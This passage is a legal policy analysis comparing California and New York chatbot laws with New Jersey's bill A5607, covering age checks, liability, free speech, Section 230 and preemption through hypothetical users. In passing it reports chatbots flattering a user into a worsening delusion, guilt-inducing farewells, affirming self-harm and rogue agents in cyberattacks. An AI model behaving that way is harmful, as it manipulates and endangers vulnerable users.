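The last two entries come from the Future of Privacy Forum. According to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026), Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, asked for AB 2023 to go to the inactive file, which holds bills legislators do not plan to vote on. The legislators who wrote AB 2023 had joined him on SB 1119, so a second bill was unnecessary.

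SB 300 had passed the Senate 38–0. It would have required operators to *prevent* sexually explicit material for minors, while SB 243 requires only reasonable measures. According to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), three trade groups objected that this requirement, combined with users' right to sue, would create "a de facto strict liability regime". The objection had merit, since a company could have been liable for one bad output despite good safeguards. But it probably didn't stop the bill, because SB 300 would have amended a part of SB 243 that SB 1119 deletes, and the Senate gave SB 1119 its final vote the day after SB 300 stopped.

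### What SB 1119 adds

SB 1119 is much more detailed than SB 243. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine users' ages, normally from data supplied by a phone's operating system or app store, or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 1, 2027, operators must also assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. This timing is better for catching a bad update than A5607's monthly schedule, but it does not require operators to reassess a chatbot that stays the same.

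By default, a child will be able to chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications off. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging emotional reliance or discouraging breaks. These rules address the 15-year-old's companion far more directly than any known provision of A5607.

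Under the enacted text, an operator must respond to a threat of self-harm by either notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents. An operator that notifies a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, must keep the relevant records for at least three years. It would then keep the 15-year-old's log until she was 18, a year longer than A5607's general limit would allow.

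The remedies are more limited than the duties. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. This largely settles how penalties are counted, which A5607 leaves open. A negligent violation affecting 1,000 children, for example, could cost at most $5 million. Children, or parents acting for them, can sue only for actual harm from violations of certain safety rules, and there is no fixed minimum award. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and a financial loss must exceed $1,000.

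An earlier draft would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages, according to successive bill summaries in CalMatters (2026). Legislators removed both provisions. The first provision was the closest California came to A5607's general duty to prevent injury, though it covered only minors and unreasonable risks. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

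SB 1119 also appears to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so those duties should end on January 1, 2027, when most new California laws take effect. Their replacements start six months later. During those six months, operators will still need a suicide protocol, but neither law will require them to remind a child to take a break.

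## New York: the companion law of 2025 and the child safety law of 2026

New York has enacted two chatbot laws in two years. The first, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to respond when users mention suicide and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The second, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will bar most chatbots, including general-purpose assistants, from flattering children, claiming to have feelings and behaving in other ways that legislators consider unsafe. Neither law gives injured users a right to sue. A pending bill, S5668 in the Senate and A222 in the Assembly, would do more for injured users, including the airline customer.

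### The companion law of 2025

New York's AI Companion Models Law was part of the 2025 state budget. It drew on two bills by Senator Kristen Gonzalez, including S5668, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025).

New York's 2025 companion law covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). A system counts as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations and the user's preferences, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that never asks about the user's feelings unprompted.

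This definition is narrower than California's, which depends on what a chatbot can do. New York also excludes customer service bots, internal business tools and anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT belongs in the last group, so the law might not cover the chatbot that Adam Raine used.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires every companion to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. Unlike California's SB 243, the law does not expressly require the protocol to prevent harmful replies. A company whose chatbot gave the hotline number and then encouraged self-harm would have to argue that it had still "addressed" the danger, which should be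 a hard argument to win.

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Adults get the notice too, even if nobody could mistake the app for a person.

The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025). Users have no right to sue under the law, according to the law firm Manatt in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Because penalties are counted by day, they avoid much of the uncertainty about A5607's penalties. An app that ran without a protocol for 90 days would owe at most $1.35 million for that failure,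 regardless of how many users it had. When the law took effect, Attorney General Letitia James said she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe AI products, WSHU (2025) reported.

### What the 2026 law bars

Gonzalez developed the second law, S9051B, with James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The Assembly passed it unanimously on June 5, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month.

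The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Eleven describe particular behavior, and the table gives an invented example of each.

| Barred for users under 18 | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | "I missed you today" |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your coach, I expect better" |
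| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | "Please don't go yet" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you lonely?" during algebra homework |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Bringing up last week's breakup |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Denying that it is software |
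| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse | Praising a child for skipping meals |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Let's keep this between us" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Continuing a role-play when the guardrails call for a crisis referral |
| Sexually explicit content | Sexual role-play |

The twelfth entry lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

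New York has in effect banned companion apps for children. Under the 2025 law's definition, a companion asks unprompted questions about emotions, and the 2026 law forbids doing this with a child.

Some of the bans are easier to apply than others. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Her organization gives the example of a chatbot telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026). This could be encouragement or flattery, and it also implies that the chatbot feels pride.

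The limit on memory is the most troubling ban. In another of the forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law has no safety exception, so the chatbot apparently could not use the earlier message to warn her. Similarly, if a girl writes on Monday that she wants to hurt herself and on Tuesday asks an ambiguous question about painkillers, the chatbot might have to ignore Monday's message when it answers. Yet the 2025 law would still require a companion app to make reasonable efforts to detect the danger. Legislators could fix this with an exception for using information to protect the user.

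### General-purpose assistants and age checks

The 2026 law covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT and Claude clearly qualify. The law exempts chatbots for customer service, efficiency, research and technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, so it covers a coding assistant that will also discuss relationships.

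The Business Council objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version of the bill, that the bill would cover educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from using them. This overstates what the law requires, since a tutoring bot can explain algebra without flattery or claims of friendship. But a company that cannot reliably suppress those features may decide that it is safest to block minors.

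An operator may offer the barred features only to users it has determined are not minors. It must give everyone else the restricted version, including adults who decline an age check. New York thus removes the incentive SB 243 gives companies not to ask users' ages.

The attorney general can write rules on how to check ages. Until such rules are in effect, operators must use a reasonable method that is hard to evade. They may take a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method, including one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must generally delete the information immediately after the check. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have only about nine weeks from the signing to prepare.

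The law applies when the user is physically in New York. It would cover a 17-year-old from Jersey City who uses an assistant at a summer job in Manhattan, but not a New York teenager who uses one on a New Jersey beach.

### What the attorney general can seek

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, an injunction and the company's profits from the violation. A court could also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Retraining a model could cost an AI lab far more than the penalties.

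Like A5607, the law does not specify how to count violations. A feature is unsafe if it produces the listed behavior "at any point" in an interaction, so a single flattering answer might be enough to make it unsafe. If each such answer counted as a separate violation, a thousand of them could bring $25 million in penalties, although a judge could choose a lower amount.

The original S9051 would have let individuals sue for damages, according to BillTrack50, but the enacted version does not. In 2025, New York legislators similarly put safeguards for AI companions into the budget without S5668's liability rules.

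### Named features or liability for injuries

An advantage of New York's approach is that the state can act before anyone is hurt. De Freitas and colleagues found guilt-inducing farewells in companion apps. A teenager could hardly prove that one such message injured her, so A5607's liability clause would do little about it. Under New York's law, an investigator could open a test account as a 13-year-old, say goodbye and save the reply as evidence. Companies also know in advance roughly what they have to remove.

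The main argument for A5607's approach is that a list covers only the harms its drafters thought of. New York's first law dealt with suicide, self-harm and the risk of mistaking a chatbot for a person. A year later, legislators added flattery, secrecy and disordered eating. The attorney general can extend the list, but only to address simulated companionship and deception, so that power probably could not cover dangerous medical advice. A liability rule could apply to a new kind of injury the first time it happened, and to users of any age.

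Liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which usually knows its product best. If the child with the peanut allergy ate the candy bar, a New Jersey provider might have to pay because its chatbot failed to account for what she had said. A New York operator might face a penalty for letting its chatbot store that information.

But compensation comes only after an injury, often years later, and only if the victim can prove what caused it. Both approaches are also less clear than their supporters suggest, because "sycophancy" is a vague word to put in a ban and A5607 leaves open whether a plaintiff must prove a defect.

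Whether a ban or liability works better depends on the feature. There is no good reason for a chatbot to tell a child to keep secrets from her parents, so a ban would prevent almost nothing useful. Memory and praise can help or harm depending on the conversation, so liability suits them better. New Jersey could combine the two by adding a short list of bans for minors to A5607.

### The three users in New York

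Suppose the three example users lived in New York and their conversations took place in 2027.

The 15-year-old would benefit most. The 2025 law would require her companion app to detect her messages about self-harm and refer her to help. The 2026 law would stop the character from expressing affection for her. If the company obeyed both laws, she would have a much plainer chatbot or none at all. If it broke them, the attorney general could seek penalties and, under the 2026 law, damages, though that law's text does not guarantee that she would receive the damages. To sue the company herself, she would have to use ordinary negligence or product liability law, whereas A5607 itself would give her a claim.

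The 2025 law would do little for the hospitalized adult. His assistant is probably outside its definition, and a suicide protocol would not address his delusion. The 2026 law bars the sycophancy that made him worse, but it was written for children and would protect him only if the lab had not established that he was an adult. The lab would then have to give him the restricted version, and the assistant's agreeable replies could violate the law. He still could not sue under it, whereas A5607 would cover him whatever his age.

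Neither law would help the airline customer. If the bot could discuss other topics, it would lose its exemption from the 2026 law, but none of the listed features concerns a wrong answer about refunds.

### S5668 and the $600 refund

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), S5668, would make a chatbot's "proprietor" responsible for ensuring that its answers match the company's formal policies. A proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot. The bill excludes outside developers that license their technology to a proprietor, so the customer's dispute would be with the airline, not the developer. A5607 might make both companies providers.

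The airline could not disclaim liability for misleading information that caused her a financial loss, even if it had told her she was talking to a bot. However, the bill sets no damages and does not expressly create a right to sue. She might therefore have to bring an existing claim, such as negligent misrepresentation, and use the bill to defeat the airline's disclaimer.

The airline could still escape liability by correcting its advice and refunding her within 30 days of her complaint. Even a partial refund might be enough, since the airline need only "substantially" cure the harm. This is a sensible way to settle a $600 dispute but a weak deterrent. If the same wrong answer cost 100 customers $600 each and only ten complained, the airline could settle those ten disputes for $6,000 and keep the other $54,000.

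The bill has no such grace period for bodily harm, and it covers harm to third parties as well as users. That could help the family of someone like Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, whom A5607's duty to users would not cover.

It also has stricter rules for companion chatbots. If a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, the proprietor would have to lock them out for at least 24 hours and show them how to contact a crisis organization. Minors would need a parent's consent, and their lockout would last at least three days. A proprietor that failed to check ages or get that consent would be strictly liable if its chatbot contributed to a minor's self-harm. The 15-year-old would have a strong claim if the proprietor of her app had skipped either step. The lockouts are harder to justify, because users may learn to hide suicidal thoughts to keep their companion.

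FIRE, the free speech group, calls S5668 a "breathtakingly broad" misinformation bill. That criticism applies more strongly to an assistant that answers political questions than to an airline's bot that misstates the airline's refund policy.

The first version of the Assembly bill covered only proprietors with more than 20 employees, but the amended version drops that limit, according to the New York State Assembly. S5668 went to a Senate committee on January 7, 2026, as BillTrack50's *NY S05668* shows. Both bills will lapse at the end of the year unless legislators pass them.

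## Federal limits: free speech, Section 230 and preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so companies could challenge A5607 in court if New Jersey enacted it. The First Amendment is the most serious obstacle, especially to liability without fault. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, is a weaker defense because a chatbot composes its own answers. Limits on a state's power over out-of-state companies should matter little if the bill covers only people in New Jersey. Congress could override the bill's liability rules, but the president cannot do so by executive order alone.

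### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

A law that restricts speech because of its message normally faces strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no narrower rule would work, and few laws pass this test. A law that restricts speech regardless of its message faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. Rules about conduct that isn't expressive usually need only a reasonable purpose.

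These tests matter for chatbots only if chatbot output is speech, and the judge in Garcia was not prepared to hold that it is. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that courts should not abandon free speech principles because of tragic cases like that one. The best argument for protection is that users have a right to receive information. If output had no protection at all, New Jersey could ban chatbot output that criticizes its governor. The best counterargument is that nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer, and companies usually disown harmful answers.

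Courts will probably give chatbot output some protection as speech, because the outcome in the governor example would be hard to accept otherwise. But they need not protect every answer equally. In testimony on Maryland's H.B. 952, a companion chatbot bill, EPIC (2026) advised legislators to target outputs that a company would not claim as its own speech, such as encouragement of suicide. It warned that a rule on outputs that "relate to" self-harm would also cover messages that discourage self-harm.

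### Liability for what a chatbot writes

New Jersey could defend A5607's duty to prevent injury as ordinary injury law. The duty mentions no topic or viewpoint, and it would cover a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions for mixing cleaning products as well as one that encourages a delusion. The Supreme Court has let general laws burden speech incidentally. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), it held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from a lawsuit for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret.

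Companies would argue that a chatbot injures people mostly through what it writes. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked Arkansas's Act 901, which barred social media platforms from using features they knew could cause harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). The listed harms included suicide, eating disorders and addiction to social media. Judge Timothy Brooks found that the provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech", according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. NetChoice says he also found the law's "should have known" standard too vague, because platforms would have to censor lawful material to protect unspecified sensitive users.

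Unlike Act 901, A5607 does not list forbidden effects, so it looks more neutral. But its duty is stricter, since a provider could be liable for an injury it had no reason to expect. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers for defamation. A chatbot provider could argue that it deserves at least the same protection when a true answer harms someone. New Jersey would reply that *Gertz* concerned damage to reputation, while A5607 concerns injuries from a product. That argument is much stronger if a user must prove a defect, because the court can then focus on a flaw in the design.

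A Minnesota case may test liability without fault for AI output. The state's law, HF 1606, bars companies from letting users create certain sexualized images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in July 2026. xAI objects that the law holds companies liable whether or not they knew about or intended the result, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint that the law lacks exceptions for images made with consent and for companies that police misuse.

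In September a district judge refused to pause Minnesota's law but did not decide the free speech question. He found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. On October 2 a federal appeals court paused the law in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts ordinarily grant such a pause only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, so the order is encouraging for AI companies. But the law bans a particular kind of image, and the court may object to that rather than to strict liability.

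The 15-year-old would have the strongest answer to a free speech defense if her chatbot character had affirmed her wish to hurt herself, because the company would be unlikely to claim that message as its opinion. The hospitalized adult's case is harder because a lab could argue that treating a strange suspicion as reasonable is part of ordinary conversation. He would have a better case if he blamed the assistant's training rather than its opinions. Garcia's distinction between design and ideas could therefore matter again under the First Amendment, even if A5607 became law.

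A trade group might struggle to have the whole clause struck down in advance. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A5607 covers chatbots ranging from airline help desks to companion apps, so a court would have many applications to compare. This requirement can prevent even a badly flawed law from being struck down for years. In June 2026, Masnick reported that a Florida social media law was going to trial even though the judge had called it "literally impossible" to obey.

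### Data rules and required notices

The bill's ban on using chat logs for advertising may face a stricter test than its ban on selling them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The Court treated the law as a restriction on speech, partly because researchers and others could still use the same records. It suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions would be easier to defend.

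A5607's ban on sales fits that suggestion because it would stop providers from selling chat logs to anyone. But the advertising rule singles out one use of the data, as Vermont's law did. The state's best defense is that advertising receives less protection than other speech and that users never intended their private conversations to serve as marketing research. New Jersey also has a stronger privacy interest than Vermont did, because a chat log may describe a user's insomnia or marriage, while Vermont's records described doctors' work.

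Recent decisions also give some support to the limits on profiling. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block SB 976, the state's law on addictive feeds. The judge ruled that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests rather than free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). A profile that labels a user impulsive could be a mirror in the same sense, but a chatbot uses the profile to compose new sentences, which looks more like speech than ranking posts does.

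In November 2025 a federal appeals court found that Florida's limits on addictive social media features for minors probably affected protected speech but were content neutral (Goldman, 2025, *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*). New Jersey could cite that decision to seek intermediate scrutiny for a rule about how providers use data.

Rules that keep minors off a service are riskier. If A5607 follows the model bill, a provider would need a parent's permission to process some children's chats. Courts disagree about comparable rules for social media. Another federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors in June 2026, Masnick and Gellis report. The same month, a Nebraska judge blocked requirements for age checks and parental consent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). In February,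 a Virginia court blocked daily time limits for minors, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). None of these rulings binds a New Jersey court.

A5607 would also require providers to publish some information about their chatbots. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can generally require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. A notice that the user is talking to software would easily meet that standard, but a warning that chatbots cause psychosis might not, because companies dispute that claim.

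Courts are already hearing similar disputes over social media warnings. A federal judge blocked Colorado's warning requirement in November 2025 (The Center Square, *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit*, 2025). A year later, NetChoice sued over New York's, arguing that the state cannot make websites deliver its messages (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). New Jersey's attorney general could reduce this risk by requiring test results, such as how often a chatbot referred users to a crisis line, and leaving out the state's own opinion of the danger.

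### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim generally cannot sue the network for it. State laws cannot impose liability that conflicts with this protection. But a company responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of that information and loses the protection.

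A lab would argue that its model learned from other people's writing and responds to what a user asks, much as a search engine does. That argument is plausible when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page, but much less so for the replies to the hospitalized adult, because no third party wrote them. The lab trained the model that composed those replies, so the lab should be at least partly responsible for them. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit.

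The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, further weakened the defense in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" shown in a video that TikTok had recommended. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it, even though a user had made the video. A chatbot goes further than TikTok's algorithm because it also writes the message.

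*Anderson* also makes it harder for a lab to claim First Amendment protection for an answer as its own speech while treating the same answer as someone else's information under Section 230. The lab could partly avoid this contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive speech, as the defendants did in *Garcia*.

Section 230 could help businesses, such as app stores, that A5607 covers only because they make a chatbot available. An app store does not write the companion's messages, so it could argue that they came from another provider. The 15-year-old would answer that she was suing the store as the seller of an unsafe product, not as a publisher. The store has the better argument if she complains only about the messages, but her argument is stronger if she complains that it sold an adult app to a child.

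An airline that uses another company's model is in between, because the airline's instructions may shape the model's answers. A companion app whose users write the characters' personalities is also in between. The app's company could blame the user who wrote the character, but the company's model still generated each reply. Section 230 would offer little defense against the data rules, because keeping or selling a chat log is not publishing another person's message.

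### Which users can New Jersey protect?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. A5607 would treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike, so a challenge on these grounds would have to argue that the bill burdens interstate trade too heavily or reaches too far beyond New Jersey.

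Companies' best evidence of a burden on interstate commerce is the Future of Privacy Forum's count of nearly 100 state chatbot bills. A provider may have to follow different rules on notices, ages and data in each state. New Jersey could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) in response. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small pens, including pigs from other states, even though the law could change farming far outside California.

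The two-year limit on chat logs would probably survive under *Ross* if it covered people in New Jersey. A company could delete only their logs or choose to delete everyone's. The exception for logs that the law requires a provider to keep should also prevent some conflicts with other states' laws, such as California's three-year rule for certain records of self-harm.

The companies would have a much stronger case if A5607 protected users everywhere, because *Ross* left room to challenge laws that directly regulate business with no connection to the state. Pizarro reported that the committee left open whether the bill does so. The definition of a user in EPIC's model bill requires no connection to the state. Read literally, it would let New Jersey penalize a California company for keeping an Ohio resident's chat log in California.

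Courts usually try to avoid that problem by presuming that a state's laws apply only within its borders. Legislators could settle it by covering only users who are in New Jersey when they use the chatbot. The bill would then protect the Philadelphia commuter at his desk in Camden but not the New Jersey student at college in Ohio. Even without that change, New Jersey's courts would ordinarily start with Ohio's injury law if the student were injured there.

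A New Jersey court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a British company's metal-cutting machine. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company in New Jersey, because it had sold through an American distributor and had not targeted the state. This defense would be unlikely to help a lab that sells subscriptions directly to New Jersey residents, but it might help a foreign lab that only supplies a model to a companion app. Chambers lists lack of personal jurisdiction among the traditional defenses in product cases.

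### What the executive order can and cannot do

Preemption means a valid federal law displaces state law, either because Congress says so or because the two conflict. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, is not a statute and cannot cancel A5607. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the order as setting up a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states on grounds including interstate commerce and preemption, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considers onerous.

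The Commerce Department was due to identify such laws by March 11, 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In April the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law itself required discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). That argument would not work against A5607, which does not require providers to treat groups differently. By July Colorado had repealed the law, though a new federal proposal still singled it out (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

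The Justice Department's filing in the Minnesota case is more relevant to New Jersey. Constantin reports that the department took no side on whether to pause Minnesota's law but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It could give the same warning about A5607. New Jersey would answer that states have traditionally governed injury law and that a policy objection is not a conflict with a federal statute. New Jersey has the better argument unless Congress acts.

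### What Congress might change

Congress has so far declined to pass a general override of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. The administration tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework, after the executive order had called for a national standard that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety. A federal law along those lines could leave the bill's protections for minors in place while removing those for adults.

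The leading product liability proposal, the AI LEAD Act from senators Durbin and Hawley, would instead explicitly classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. An injured user could sue on grounds such as unsafe design or inadequate warnings. As introduced in September 2025, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give people stronger protection.

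A5607 and the AI LEAD Act could therefore operate together. If A5607 is read to require a defect, a New Jersey user would have similar state and federal claims. If it is read to cover any injury, a company might argue that it conflicts with a federal system based on defects. New Jersey could reply that the federal bill allows stronger state protections, including liability without a defect.

Other federal proposals would also add duties or liability:

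- **The People-First Chatbot Act** would preserve state laws that protect users at least as well.
- **A bill from senators Andy Kim of New Jersey and Jon Husted of Ohio** would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A company could obey those rules and A5607 at the same time, so the rules alone would not displace New Jersey's liability clause.
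- **A bipartisan Senate push in fall 2026** sought civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models that are misused, for example in cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. Its aim was to give companies more reason to prevent harm.

Any of these bills that expire when the current Congress ends could be reintroduced with different preemption clauses, and a single sentence in such a clause could determine whether federal law overrides A5607's liability rules.

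### Could A5607 survive losing a provision?

| Provision | Main federal risk | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without proof of a defect | Free speech; a future federal override | High |
| Parental consent, if included | Free speech | High for older teenagers |
| Ban on using chat logs for advertising | Free speech | Moderate |
| Required publication | Compelled speech | Depends on the attorney general's rules |
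| Product status, with proof of a defect | Free speech, if the claim concerns ideas | Fairly low |
| Sale ban, two-year limit, downloads and data security | Coverage of users outside New Jersey | Low if limited to users in the state |

A5607 could probably survive losing any one of these provisions. EPIC's model bill has a severability clause, which would help if A5607 included it, but the official statement on A5607 does not mention one. New Jersey has a general statute that favors keeping the valid parts of a law, and its courts ask whether legislators would have wanted those parts to stand alone. The ban on selling chat logs, for example, works without the liability clause. The Nebraska judge who blocked a parental consent requirement left in place a provision for a dashboard that lets parents monitor their children's accounts.

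A court could strike down only part of the liability section. If it removed the duty to prevent every injury but kept the sentence that makes chatbots products, users could still sue under the 1987 Product Liability Act. EPIC's suggested rewrite of Maryland's H.B. 952 similarly deletes a duty to prevent injury but keeps product status and strict liability. After such a ruling in New Jersey, the hospitalized adult would be in the same position as under the defect reading.

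## The committee vote, rival New Jersey bills and the steps left

A5607 has cleared one committee of the New Jersey Assembly. It still needs approval from a second committee, both houses of the legislature and Governor Mikie Sherrill before the two-year session ends in January 2028. That is enough time, but a narrower bill on companion chatbots probably has a better chance of passing, because other states have already passed similar laws.

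### The hearing on October 19

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor A5607, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor, Giella reports. Danielsen chairs the Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which heard the bill. A chair largely decides which bills get a hearing, and LegiScan's *New Jersey Legislature* lists 378 bills in this committee. The committee voted on A5607 two weeks after its introduction.

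Five members voted for the bill, one voted against it and one abstained. Pizarro reported that Danielsen described the bill as ensuring that providers were "taking care not to cause injury". This sounds more like negligence than the strict liability in A5607, under which a provider could be liable however careful it had been. Members who relied on his description may have underestimated the liability clause.

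Antwan McClellan, a Republican, opposed the bill, but Pizarro does not say why. Paul Kanitra, also a Republican, talked about cavemen who had not discovered fire and were "now trying to stomp it out quickly", then abstained. His complaint would apply to almost any regulation of AI. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, said she had "certain reservations" but voted yes. The bill would have had four of the seven votes without hers, so her doubts matter more for the full Assembly, where she will vote again if the bill gets that far.

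The preview text for Pizarro's article reads "The Assembly passed A-5607", which is wrong because the full Assembly has not voted. The article correctly reports a committee vote, in which seven of the Assembly's 80 members took part.

All the reported testimony supported the bill. Kara Williams of EPIC, which co-wrote the model bill, praised A5607's "robust liability framework", EPIC reported. Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for two consumer groups, called the bill "the right approach" and said chatbots affect people of all ages.

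EPIC's written testimony listed harms including suicide, violence against others, financial scams and damaged reputations, according to Giella. A5607 would not help with all of these, because its duty to prevent injury protects only users. EPIC also wrote that chatbots were "almost entirely unregulated". That describes New Jersey better than the country as a whole, because 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026), an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

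Neither Pizarro nor EPIC mentions a company or trade group testifying against A5607. The industry will probably speak against the bill if it advances. In February, CCIA (2026), the technology trade association that also criticized California's SB 243, opposed one New Jersey bill on social media and testified against another on online safety. It objected on free speech and privacy grounds and could raise both against A5607.

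### From Appropriations to the governor

The Assembly Appropriations Committee received A5607 on October 19 and had not acted on it by November 17, Giella reports. No outlet has reported a committee vote since. The committee reviews bills that could cost the state money, and A5607 would have the attorney general write rules and police companies.

The committee can approve the bill, amend it or take no action. On May 11 it received A4729, which would require a disclosure when AI chatbots give voters information about elections. Legilist's *A 4729* (2026) lists no later action on that bill. Danielsen could schedule a vote on A5607 in his own committee, but another chair sets the agenda in Appropriations.

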